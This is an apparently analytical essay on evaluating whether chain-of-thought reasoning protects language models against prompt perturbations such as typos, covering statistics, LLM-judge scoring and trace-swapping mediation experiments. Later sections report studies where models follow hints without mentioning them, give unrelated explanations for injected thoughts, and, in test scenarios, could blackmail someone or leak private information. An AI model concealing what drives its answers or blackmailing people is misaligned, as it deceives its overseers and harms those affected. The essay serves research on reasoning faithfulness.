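Claude's clean accuracy was 92%, so reasoning could raise it by at most 8 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such a ceiling effect may explain why chain-of-thought prompting didn't help on MathQA or on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Their other possible explanation is that the benefits of reasoning differ from task to task.

Easy questions can also hide the damage that a perturbation does. A typo may lower the probability of the right letter from 99% to 70%, but if the model always gives its most likely answer, its accuracy won't change. Measured by accuracy, reasoning that prevented this drop in probability would seem to give no protection. Both the damage and the protection would be easier to detect on harder questions, where right and wrong answers are closer in probability.

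Weak models have the reverse problem. Guessing on a test with four options gives about 25% accuracy, so a model with a clean accuracy of 30% can lose only about 5 points before it does no better than guessing. If reasoning raises its clean accuracy to 60%, it can lose 35 points, so a larger drop with reasoning wouldn't show that reasoning had made the model more brittle. Reporting the four accuracies side by side for each benchmark lets readers see where a ceiling or a floor limits the comparison.

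### What the significance test can show

A p-value of 0.005 means that an interaction term this large would rarely arise by chance if reasoning gave no protection. The table lists a standard error of 0.3 points for the interaction term, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.8-point estimate is roughly 0.2 to 1.4 points. The p-value also depends on the sample size. With a tenth as many answers, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the same estimate would be indistinguishable from zero. If the averages are right and protection is 0.41 points, the interval includes zero even with the full sample, running from about −0.2 to 1.0 points, so whether the result is significant depends on which estimate is correct.

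The standard error may be inaccurate because the regression accounts for differences between benchmarks and between perturbations but not between questions, and answers to versions of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If a quarter of the 247,612 answers came from clean prompts, treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of about 0.27 points, close to the one in the table.

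Ignoring these links can make an estimate look more or less precise than it is, and both effects are present here. Miller shows that comparing two models question by question usually shrinks the standard error, because the difficulty of each question cancels out. He also found that on benchmarks with groups of related questions, the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one.

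One solution is to average over each question's perturbed versions and then calculate protection for that question, as in the last column of the invented example. The standard error comes from the spread of these values across questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases. A regression with a term for each question can serve the same purpose. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that such a regression reproduces Miller's formulas for two language models and extends them to more.

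More questions can't make up for having only three perturbations. The regression treats the three as a sample from a wider range of possible perturbations, which is partly why its estimate of the drop, 3.9 points with a standard error of 4.4, is very imprecise. But it assumes that reasoning protects equally against all perturbations, so the small p-value for protection isn't evidence that reasoning would protect against a fourth. That assumption is doubtful, because in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, the difference in robustness between code models with and without chain-of-thought prompting depended more on the perturbation than on the prompting. Evaluators should report protection for each perturbation separately before they average it.

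Before running such an experiment, evaluators should decide how much protection would matter in practice and check whether their sample is large enough to detect it. Walter and Belo warn that trials with two treatments are often too small to detect interactions. As a rough guide, if reasoning changes the effect of a perturbation on one question in ten, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, an evaluator would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting 2 points of protection at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting 0.41 points would take about 47,000.

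Repeated runs can reduce these numbers. In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repetition should help more when estimating protection, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out and random variation between runs makes up more of the remaining variance.

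## Scoring the reasoning trace

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.38 points of accuracy under perturbation even with chain-of-thought prompting. To see whether damaged reasoning accounted for that loss, Romanou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, act as a judge and rate the quality of Claude's traces.

The judge's prompt contained the question, the answer options, the correct answer and Claude's trace with the final answer removed. It also included instructions to rate only the reasoning process and ignore whether Claude had answered correctly. The judge gave four ratings from 0 to 100 and then an overall rating on the same scale, all in a single reply.

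| Criterion | What the judge had to assess |
|---|---|
| Logical coherence | Whether each step follows from the previous one, without contradictions |
| Step completeness | Whether the trace contains every necessary step |
| Clarity | Whether the trace is easy to follow and defines its terms |
| Answer justification | Whether the reasoning supports the chosen answer and rules out the others |

In the rubric, scores up to 30 are low, 31 to 70 are medium, and above 70 are high. All the ratings were strongly correlated (0.9 or above), so Romanou and colleagues analysed only the overall score.

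### Two associations and a proposed mechanism

Traces from clean prompts scored 89.21 on average. In a regression on 123,329 traces, perturbation lowered the score by 2.15 points, with a standard error of 0.07. The paper's text reports a drop of 2.61 points, more than six standard errors from the regression estimate, so rounding can't explain the difference.

Both figures are small compared with the variation between traces. The standard deviation within a benchmark is about 11 points, so a fall of 2.15 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random clean trace would outscore a random perturbed one only about 55% of the time. The average perturbed trace scores about 87, well inside the rubric's high band.

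Romanou and colleagues also found that each extra point of quality in the reasoning trace was associated with 1.1 percentage points higher accuracy.

From these two associations they infer that perturbations cause wrong answers by lowering the quality of the reasoning.

### Multiplying the two associations

A simple mediation analysis would go one step further and multiply the two numbers. The first is how much the perturbation changes the trace, and the second is how much accuracy changes with the trace. Their product estimates the indirect effect. Romanou and colleagues don't do this calculation, but their figures make it possible:

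2.15 × 0.011 = 0.0237, or about 2.4 percentage points

When Claude reasoned, input perturbations lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points. At face value, damage to the reasoning trace explains the entire drop, with no direct effect from the perturbations.

The paper gives two figures for the fall in reasoning quality, and its results imply two figures for the drop in accuracy, so the match between them is less exact than it looks.

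| Fall in quality | Accuracy drop with reasoning | Estimated indirect effect | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 (regression table) | 2.38 (averages) | 2.4 | 99% |
| 2.61 (text) | 2.38 (averages) | 2.9 | 121% |
| 2.15 (regression table) | 3.1 (accuracy regression) | 2.4 | 76% |
| 2.61 (text) | 3.1 (accuracy regression) | 2.9 | 93% |

The multiplication also works only if each point of quality adds the same amount of accuracy everywhere on the scale, which is impossible here. Claude answered 93% of clean prompts correctly, and its traces on clean prompts had an average quality score of 89. If every further point added 1.1 points of accuracy, traces with a perfect score would be right about 105% of the time. So a point must add less accuracy near the top of the scale than it does on average.

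So it matters how the average fall of 2.15 points is distributed across traces. If every trace lost about two points, few answers would probably become wrong. If three traces in 100 lost about 70 points and the rest stayed the same, two or three answers in 100 could easily become wrong. The second pattern would fit the proposed mechanism much better, and a histogram of the changes in score would show which one occurred.

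### Other ways to get the same numbers

Even an exact match would be weak evidence, because several other processes could produce both associations.

One alternative explanation is that hard questions lead to both worse traces and more wrong answers. For example, easy questions might get traces scoring 95 and be answered correctly 99% of the time, while hard questions get traces scoring 75 and are answered correctly 77% of the time. Accuracy would then rise by 22 points over 20 points of quality, or 1.1 per point, the figure in *Brittlebench*, even if a better trace made no difference to the answer to any given question. The regression on quality scores controlled for differences between benchmarks but not between questions, so question difficulty could account for much of the 0.011 coefficient. Difficulty matters less for the 2.15-point fall, because clean and perturbed prompts share the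 same questions.

The shared-damage route, in which misreading the prompt damages both the trace and the answer, fits the numbers equally well. In that case, the product would count the whole accuracy loss as an indirect effect.

The judge may also have rewarded traces for reaching the right answer. Removing the final answer hides little, since a trace for the juggler problem that ends in "8 / 2 = 4" still shows its conclusion, and the judge had the correct answer to compare it with. An instruction to ignore correctness may not prevent this. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a known bias, fallacy oversight, in which judges ignore flawed steps and consider only whether the final result is correct.

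This bias alone can't explain the fall in quality, though. Traces with right answers score about 16 points higher than traces with wrong ones, based on an estimate from the published regressions (0.011 times the variance of the quality scores, 121.21, divided by the variance of accuracy, 0.0828). If perturbation only turned another 2.38% of the answers wrong, and the traces behind them scored 16 points lower, average quality would fall by 0.4 points. Most of the 2.15-point fall must therefore come from other changes in the traces.

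That lends some support to Romanou and colleagues, because it suggests that perturbations affect traces even when the answer doesn't change. But more than nine in ten answers to perturbed prompts were right, so many of the traces that lost points probably still led to a correct answer. In those cases, either the damage was too slight to change the answer or the judge penalised something harmless.

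Some noise in a trace may be harmless copying, since models sometimes reproduce the prompt's errors in their output, as Qwen3 32B did when it wrote code with split words. If Claude writes "hlaf" in its trace, the trace is less clear but its logic is unaffected. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, inserted true but irrelevant statements into otherwise coherent reasoning. Nearly all the judges they tested became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a stronger effect. A disruption that introduces no error can therefore still lower a judge's opinion.

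Separate ratings should reveal this, since copied typos should lower clarity but not coherence. But the ratings correlate at 0.9 or more, so any two share at least 81% of their variance. They may all reflect one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a benchmark of chat responses, where most criteria correlated above 0.93. Alternatively, good traces may really be good in every respect. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations, so it remains unclear whether the perturbations damaged Claude's logic or only its presentation.

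### When "intact" comes to mean "correct"

The claim that reasoning protects against perturbations only when it is intact becomes circular if a trace's score partly depends on whether the answer is right. A right answer would then count as evidence that the reasoning was intact. No experiment could refute the claim, because whenever a model answered correctly from a messy trace, a judge who knew the answer could decide that the trace was good enough.

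The problem is worse because Romanou and colleagues use the link between the scores and accuracy both as evidence that the scores measure something meaningful and as half of the proposed mechanism. If knowledge of the correct answer influenced the scores, the link would be weak evidence for either.

To avoid this, an evaluator has to define "intact" without reference to the answer and before looking at the results. For the juggler problem, a trace could count as intact if it uses the right number of balls, halves it twice and makes no arithmetic error up to its last step. A model could then give the wrong answer after an intact trace, or the right answer after a damaged one, and either result would help test the claim.

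An intact trace shouldn't be defined by a fixed score such as 70, because the same trace can get very different scores from different judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge answers as accurate or inaccurate. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

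### The comparison that is missing

Romanou and colleagues ask whether reasoning helps when it is good and hurts when it is compromised. They report an association between trace quality and accuracy, but it doesn't account for how well Claude would have done on the same questions without reasoning. The invented figures below, all for perturbed prompts, show why this matters.

| | Direct answers | With reasoning | Benefit of reasoning |
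|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, low-scoring traces | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Model A, high-scoring traces | 95% | 97% | +2 |
| Model B, low-scoring traces | 75% | 62% | −13 |
| Model B, high-scoring traces | 90% | 97% | +7 |

The two models are equally accurate with reasoning, so trace quality is associated with accuracy to the same degree in both. For model A, the quality score only shows which questions were easy, while model B gains accuracy from good traces and loses it from bad ones, as the claim predicts. Only the column of direct answers shows this difference.

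The test gives each perturbed question a score of +1 if the answer was right only with reasoning, −1 if it was right only without reasoning, and 0 if reasoning made no difference to whether it was right. If intact reasoning is what helps, this score should rise with the quality of the trace, as rated by a judge who doesn't know the correct answer. Romanou and colleagues already have paired answers for Claude, so the main new work would be rescoring the traces.

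A ceiling effect could hide a real link between trace quality and the benefit of reasoning, because the best traces tend to come from easy questions, where direct answers are nearly always right. Evaluators should therefore compare questions of similar difficulty and use separate runs to estimate that difficulty. If they used the same direct answers to sort the questions and to calculate the benefit, a few unlucky wrong answers would make a question look hard and reasoning look helpful.

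A positive result would only be a correlation, and showing that the trace changes the answer requires experiments that exchange traces between prompts. Finding no correlation in a test large enough to detect a useful benefit would be strong evidence against the claim.

### A better way to score traces

The first change is to withhold the correct answer from the judge. The drawback is that hard problems are difficult to judge without the answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that, in mathematical reasoning, more difficult samples were also harder to judge.

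A weak judge may also accept wrong answers because the reasoning is fluent. Tu and colleagues had models judge Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead accepted fewer answers with the reasoning (18.8%) than without it (43.0%). Strong judges are the safer choice, although even they accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5 Thinking was a sensible choice in one respect, because *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were less biased when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

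Judges also do better with single steps than with whole traces. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. They asked three judges to assess only that step, given the steps before it, and then to find the error in the full solution. They repeated both tasks on the original solutions to count false alarms.

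| Judge | Bad steps caught | Good steps wrongly flagged | Flawless solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

When given the full solution, the judges usually detected that it contained an error, but they identified the right step in only 56% to 68% of cases. They were also poor at detecting gaps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still scored the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. GPT-5 Thinking was not among the three judges and may do better, but "step completeness" is one of the four criteria in *Brittlebench* and needs checking.

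Part of the problem is that a judge model can fill in a missing step itself. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model drew a conclusion without citing the rule that justified it. The judge models accepted the step, but a formal verifier, a program that checks whether each step follows from the stated premises, rejected it. A program should check the reasoning where the task allows it, as with arithmetic.

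Judging each criterion in a separate call may reduce the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that this halved the effect for student essays. The evidence is mixed, however. Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the scores considerably but didn't change how the models ranked.

The evaluator should also compare traces within questions. The judge scores traces from the clean and perturbed versions of each question, unlabelled and in random order, and the evaluator analyses the differences. Running each version several times would show whether better traces for the same question are more likely to lead to right answers. Comparing within questions removes the effect of question difficulty, which may have inflated the 0.011.

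All the scores must come from the same version of the judge. Sunkavalli found that replacing a judge with a newer version shifted its scores by up to 13% of the scale, several times the fall of about 2% in *Brittlebench*. Averaging repeated calls doesn't solve this, because it makes a biased score more stable but not more accurate.

### Checking the judge against people

*Brittlebench* reports human checks of the judges used to assess whether perturbations and paraphrases preserved the original meaning, but it reports no human check of the judge used to score the reasoning traces. How closely such a judge's scores match human scores depends on what is being judged.

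A judge can agree almost perfectly with people on a narrow question. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether a model had mostly tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 traces, Cohen's kappa was 0.94 between the judge and each of two people, and 0.96 between the two people. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) used broader criteria on 120 responses. Agreement with experts was 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency, but only 0.62 for how well the reasoning was structured.

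Explaining why reasoning failed is harder still. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted the errors of twelve models into types. One type was noticing a necessary part of a problem and then dropping or misapplying it, and the judge assigned that label 1.81 times as often as native speakers did. Half of the failures fitted more than one type, and swapping the order of two tests changed the most common type for eleven of the twelve models. A label such as "misread the typo" would need the same checks before anyone used it to explain a drop in accuracy.

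The traces that people rate to validate the judge must include some from perturbed prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores how models plan experiments, acknowledges that human ratings of traces written under one prompt don't directly validate the judge's scores for traces written under another. A judge could match human ratings on clean traces and still mark down traces from perturbed prompts for repeating the prompt's typos.

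Agreement with labels can also be misleading. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods blind to the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A more direct check is to take sound traces, add a few typos to one copy of each and a single false step to another, and have the judge score both. If the typos lower the score as much as the false step does, the score can't show whether a perturbation has damaged the reasoning.

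## Testing whether a damaged trace causes the wrong answer

A judge's scores can show that worse traces and wrong answers occur together, but not that the trace caused the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which tests whether models rely on the intermediate steps they write, points out that a model may reach its answer by a shortcut from the prompt and also write a trace that happens to agree with it. To test whether the trace caused the answer, an experimenter has to change the trace and the prompt separately, keeping the other fixed each time.

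Causal mediation analysis can test whether a damaged trace causes the wrong answer. It measures the perturbation's indirect effect on accuracy, which passes through the trace (the mediator), and its direct effect, which does not.

### Four pairings of prompt and trace

In the experiment, the model first works through the juggler problem twice, writing one trace from the clean prompt and another from the prompt that contains "hlaf". The experimenter cuts off each trace before the answer. The model then answers four times, once for each combination of prompt and trace. In two of these runs the traces are swapped, so the model sees the clean question followed by reasoning about the misspelt one, or the reverse.

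The unswapped pairings need the same cutting and reinserting as the swapped ones, because otherwise any harm from the handling would look like an effect of the swap. The experimenter repeats all this over many questions, with several traces per prompt, and averages the results. These accuracies are invented:

| | Clean trace | Perturbed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 90% | 84% |
| Perturbed prompt | 86% | 74% |

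A "perturbed trace" is simply one that the model wrote from the perturbed prompt, and it may contain no error. If *A*(prompt, trace) stands for the accuracy of a pairing, the effects are

total effect = *A*(clean, clean) − *A*(perturbed, perturbed) = 90 − 74 = 16

direct effect = *A*(clean, clean) − *A*(perturbed, clean) = 90 − 86 = 4

indirect effect = *A*(clean, clean) − *A*(clean, perturbed) = 90 − 84 = 6

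interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect = 16 − 4 − 6 = 6

The total effect is the accuracy drop with reasoning. The perturbed prompt alone lowers accuracy by 4 points and the perturbed trace alone lowers it by 6, but together they lower it by 16. The 6 points beyond the sum of the separate drops are the interaction. It could arise if a model with "half" in its prompt detects that the trace left out a halving, while a model with only "hlaf" does not. The interaction can also be negative, for instance when the perturbed prompt and the perturbed trace cause errors on the same questions, which makes the combined drop smaller than the sum of the separate drops.

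Because of the interaction, the share of the drop that the trace explains depends on the direction of the swap. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which deals with swaps of a model's internal values, calls the two directions noising and denoising. Noising puts the perturbed trace under the clean prompt and lowers accuracy by 6 points, or 38% of the drop. Denoising puts the clean trace under the perturbed prompt and raises accuracy from 74 to 86, recovering 12 points, or 75% of the drop. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which also gives 12 points. The noising figure measures how much harm a perturbed trace does by itself, and the denoising figure measures how much a repaired trace would help a user whose prompt still contains the typo. Publishing all four accuracies lets readers calculate both.

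If a perturbation damages the trace and the answer separately, this design counts the damage to the answer as a direct effect. In that case, a clean trace doesn't restore the correct answer under the perturbed prompt, and a perturbed trace doesn't make the answer wrong under a clean prompt.

Two further conditions, in which the model answers each prompt without a trace, show whether reasoning protects against the perturbation. Suppose that accuracy without reasoning falls from 80% to 65%, a drop of 15 points. The drop with reasoning is 16 points, so the reasoning the model writes for the perturbed prompt gives no protection. When the model keeps its clean trace, however, the drop is only the direct effect of 4 points, so an intact trace would provide 11 points of protection. This pattern would be consistent with Romanou and colleagues' claim. If the drop were still about 15 points with a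 clean trace, even intact reasoning would not protect the model, and the claim would be wrong.

### What happened with answer hints

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this kind of analysis on hints that point to a particular answer, to test whether a trace that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. Their main experiments used three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and three sets of multi-step questions (OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy). Each hint favoured a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer.

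| Hint | Form | Larger effect on the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | A sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours the option | Depended on the model and dataset |
| Metadata | The option given as the answer in XML, a format for labelling data | Usually direct |
| Black squares | Squares marking the right answers in four solved examples and the suggested option in the question | Usually indirect |

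The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the hinted option, rather than accuracy. The direct effect was the rise in this probability when they added the hint to the prompt but kept the trace written without it. The indirect effect was the rise when they left the hint out of the prompt but substituted the trace written with it. These comparisons use only three of the four pairings of prompt and trace, so they don't measure the interaction between prompt and trace.

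With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, but smaller for Gemma-3-4B on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. Zaman and Srivastava attribute the difference between the other two hints to their form. In their explanation, the metadata gives the model an answer, which the trace may then only justify, while the squares are subtler and can affect the answer only through the reasoning.

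A cruder test on larger models fits this explanation. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer in 1 of 471 metadata cases on OpenbookQA and in none of 188 on StrategyQA. In the black-squares cases on StrategyQA, it changed 11 of 32 answers. So even within one model, how much the trace affects the answer depends on what is wrong with the prompt, and a result for typos may not hold for padding.

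Qwen-3-32B, the only reasoning model in the study, behaved differently. With metadata hints, its indirect effect was negative on both datasets tested, meaning that the trace written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than the unhinted trace did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces in reasoning models may work against this kind of hint. Similarly, a typo might make a model reason more carefully because the question looks garbled. Its accuracy might drop by 10 points, with a direct effect of 13 and an indirect effect of −3. Trace damage could not explain that drop, because the trace would be reducing it.

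The analysis covered cases in which the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in its trace, so these results don't describe a typical question.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tracked a hint's influence through the reasoning trace. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had swayed a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each chose one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace after every sentence, put the part before the cut after the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Hinted traces also contained "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

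### Why hints can't stand in for typos

The hint experiments show that a change in the prompt can act through the trace and that the four-way design can detect this effect. They don't measure how much of the accuracy drop from a typo such as "hlaf" occurs through the trace. A hint adds information that pushes the model towards one answer, which the trace can then support, whereas a typo makes existing information harder to read without favouring any answer.

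Searches of the preprint literature found no study that applies the design to typos, spacing changes or paraphrases, although one may exist. Zhu and colleagues come closest on typos, but they crossed the model's internal attention and token content instead of exchanging traces. *Brittlebench* includes both perturbations and traces but does not swap the traces. So far, the evidence that damaged traces cause the accuracy drop is correlational.

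Any such study would need a control for the swap itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) warns that any edit to a prompt may change a model's output, so only the part of an effect that exceeds the effect of a harmless edit should count. Filler words could serve as the harmless edit, since Zhu and colleagues found that adding phrases such as "um" and "you know" at 10% of positions on GSM8K barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy, from 84.5% to 84.0%. If traces written from prompts with filler words also lower accuracy when placed under the clean prompt, that loss comes from the swap and should be subtracted from the indirect effect of typos.

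### Copied answers

The most serious pitfall is that a model may copy its answer from the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) shows how strong this tendency is. The researchers took questions that require facts from more than one paragraph and changed the answer throughout the supporting text, for example by giving Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. Models wrote one trace from the original text and another from the edited text, and the researchers tested all four pairings of text and trace. The edits change the correct answer, so they do not preserve meaning, but they show whether a model follows the text or the trace when the two disagree.

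When the models continued from the stored trace as if it were their own reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of the conflicts. For two Qwen3 models, the last line of the trace alone gave accuracy within 2 points of the full trace. In another test, the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Four Qwen3 models gave that title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, although they still had the full evidence.

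If a model copies the answer stated at the end of its trace, the trace would appear to cause nearly all of the accuracy drop in a typo experiment. The model would answer correctly when given a clean trace that ends in 4 and incorrectly when given a perturbed trace that ends in 8, whatever the prompt. Copying may account for some of Zaman and Srivastava's results, because the sample traces in their paper end with an answer.

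The trace for the juggler problem should stop after "16 / 2 = 8 balls are golf balls", which leaves the second halving to the model. Deleting only "The answer is 4" would leave the answer visible in the line above, "8 / 2 = 4". With the shorter trace, a model that can't read "hlaf" will answer 8 even though the trace is clean, and the error will correctly count as a direct effect of the typo. In multiple-choice questions, a trace may start to favour one option long before its last line, so it has to be cut before that point.

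An early cut also has a drawback, because it removes part of the reasoning under test. The model then works out the remaining steps partly from the perturbed prompt, so damage to those steps counts toward the direct effect instead of the indirect one. The best solution is to report results for several cuts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this when it exchanges traces between two training stages of a model, cutting them after one third, after two thirds and just before the final answer. The study also identifies 10 problems that both versions of the model solved without any reasoning, but for which one version's trace ended in a wrong answer. These problems are a stronger test of whether the trace matters, because the model didn't need one to answer correctly. The study concludes that the supplied reasoning has a clear causal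 effect on the output.

The result also depends on how the experimenter presents the trace. Li, Shi and Li compared continuation with a separate request that put the trace in the user's message and the evidence last. On one dataset, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of conflicts under continuation and 78.0% with the separate request. Across three models and two datasets, the separate request raised this share by 29.9 to 60.6 points. The traces and evidence were identical, so an evaluator could make the indirect effect look large or small just by choosing the format. Continuation is better for explaining ordinary errors, since a model normally answers right after its own thinking.

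Deleting the trace is easier than swapping it, but it doesn't show how the model treats a wrong trace. In the same experiment, when text and trace agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points in both formats. A deletion test would therefore have found no difference between the formats, even though the model treats a wrong trace very differently in each.

### Traces that don't fit the prompt

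A swapped trace may also contain text that the model would never have written from the new prompt. For example, a trace from a perturbed prompt might say that "hlaf" probably means "half", which makes no sense after a clean prompt that doesn't contain "hlaf". The model may disregard such a trace, and the test will then underestimate the indirect effect.

Macar and colleagues found signs of this in scenarios where a model agent could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the model's trace to discourage these actions. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from another model or from the same model in a different context, had little effect on the decision. The effect was much larger when they had the model generate many continuations at that point and picked one with the intended meaning, and for some kinds of sentence the unwanted behaviour disappeared.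 Inserting one sentence is less natural than replacing a whole trace, so the problem may be milder in the four-way design.

Models seldom report that someone has altered their traces. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), Napa, Singh and colleagues altered half of the traces of four open-weight reasoning models and told the models that this might have happened. The models' judgements were only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly, even when the researchers had replaced the entire trace with another model's. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. A model is therefore unlikely to recognise a swap experiment and deliberately change its behaviour. But a model can fail to report an odd sentence and still give it little weight, so the result doesn't rule out the problem that Macar and colleagues describe.

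One safeguard is to use only traces the model wrote from the prompt being tested, so that every trace fits the prompt. Suppose the model writes 50 traces from the same perturbed prompt, of which 30 apply both halvings and 20 miss one. The experimenter cuts them at matching points and has the model answer several times from each. A standard language model computes its next token from the preceding text alone, so with the prompt fixed, any reliable difference between the answers must come from the traces. This comparison can't show what a clean prompt would have changed, and it fails if every trace makes the same mistake, so the swaps are still needed.

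A clean trace might also restore accuracy because it repeats the question, whatever the quality of the reasoning that follows. Many models begin by restating the question, so a clean trace that opens with "half of the golf balls are blue" gives the model a correct copy of the words that the typo damaged. Zaman and Srivastava had a similar problem and had to leave out one combination of model, dataset and hint because all of its traces contained words from the hint. For typos, an extra condition can test this by giving the model the perturbed prompt and only the opening restatement. If that restores as much accuracy as the whole clean trace, the correct copy of the question is enough to explain the recovery.

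### Content is not the same as quality

Even a clean indirect effect shows only that the trace's content affects the answer, whereas Romanou and colleagues' claim is about the trace's quality. The trace "16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, and the golf balls are blue" is coherent and easy to follow, but it leads to the wrong answer because it gets one fact about the juggler wrong. A judge without the correct answer might give it a high score, even though it would produce as large an indirect effect as any rambling trace could.

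Models can also reach correct answers after writing invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step of a trace against the problem. The models trained on traces with a scrambled section wrote such sections themselves, so none of their traces passed the check. They still solved a substantial share of the problems, although heavier corruption eventually destroyed this ability. Unlike a model that encounters a typo, these models had learned to write invalid traces. But the result shows that a trace can help a model without being intact in the ordinary sense, which counts against the stricter claim that reasoning helps "only when" it is intact.

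To separate the two, an evaluator can give the model the same kind of edited traces that can test a judge, one with added typos and one with a single changed fact. If only the changed fact lowers accuracy, then "damage to the reasoning" means misreading the question, and a general score for coherence and clarity measures the wrong thing. Experiments that plant errors in traces usually do so to study a different question, whether the model recovers.

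### Do traces do the work at all?

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether written reasoning produces answers or mostly accompanies them. The strongest evidence that it can produce them comes from experiments that insert text into the reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that nearly always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then placed a thought at the start of the model's trace telling it to leave that item out, with either a plausible reason or an extreme one (hatred of humans). The table shows how often the item still appeared.

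| Model | No injection | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

The prompt was the same throughout, so the injected text caused the change. Text in a trace can therefore change the answer, and a misreading there could well do the same. This doesn't show how often typos change answers this way, because the test differs from a typo in two respects. These lists have no correct answer to compete with the injected thought, and that thought is an explicit order, unlike a misread "hlaf".

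The study also rules out the simplest alternative to a swap experiment, asking the model. When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-8B cited the extreme reason in 1.0% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5.1% and Qwen3-235B in 17.9%. In the other cases, the models usually gave an unrelated explanation.

On the other side, Wang (2026) argues in the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states and that the written trace shows only part of it. Wang cites experiments in which researchers could use those states to predict whether an answer would be correct before the text revealed it, or could improve reasoning by adjusting the states without any written steps. Wang compares this view with two others. One is that the written text does the reasoning, and the other is that the benefit comes from extra computation,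 whatever the text says. The second is supported by evidence that some models keep much of the benefit of written reasoning on certain tasks when meaningless filler replaces it.

If Wang is right, a typo lowers accuracy mostly by disturbing the model's internal states, and the faulty trace is largely a side effect. The four-way test should then find a large direct effect and a small indirect one, and repairing traces should recover little accuracy. If reasoning protects a model through extra computation, a filler trace as long as the real one should work about as well as intact reasoning. That result would undermine the idea that reasoning has to be intact, and adding filler traces to the four pairings would be an easy way to check for it.

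Wang treats the internal view as a default hypothesis. Experiments could overturn it, for instance by repeatedly showing that changes to the written text affect answers more than comparable changes to internal states when computation is held equal. Wang also accepts that written steps can be essential in tasks that force a model to work through them. Long arithmetic may be such a task, while factual multiple-choice questions often aren't, so corrupted traces could account for a different share of the accuracy drop on GSM8K than on MMLU.

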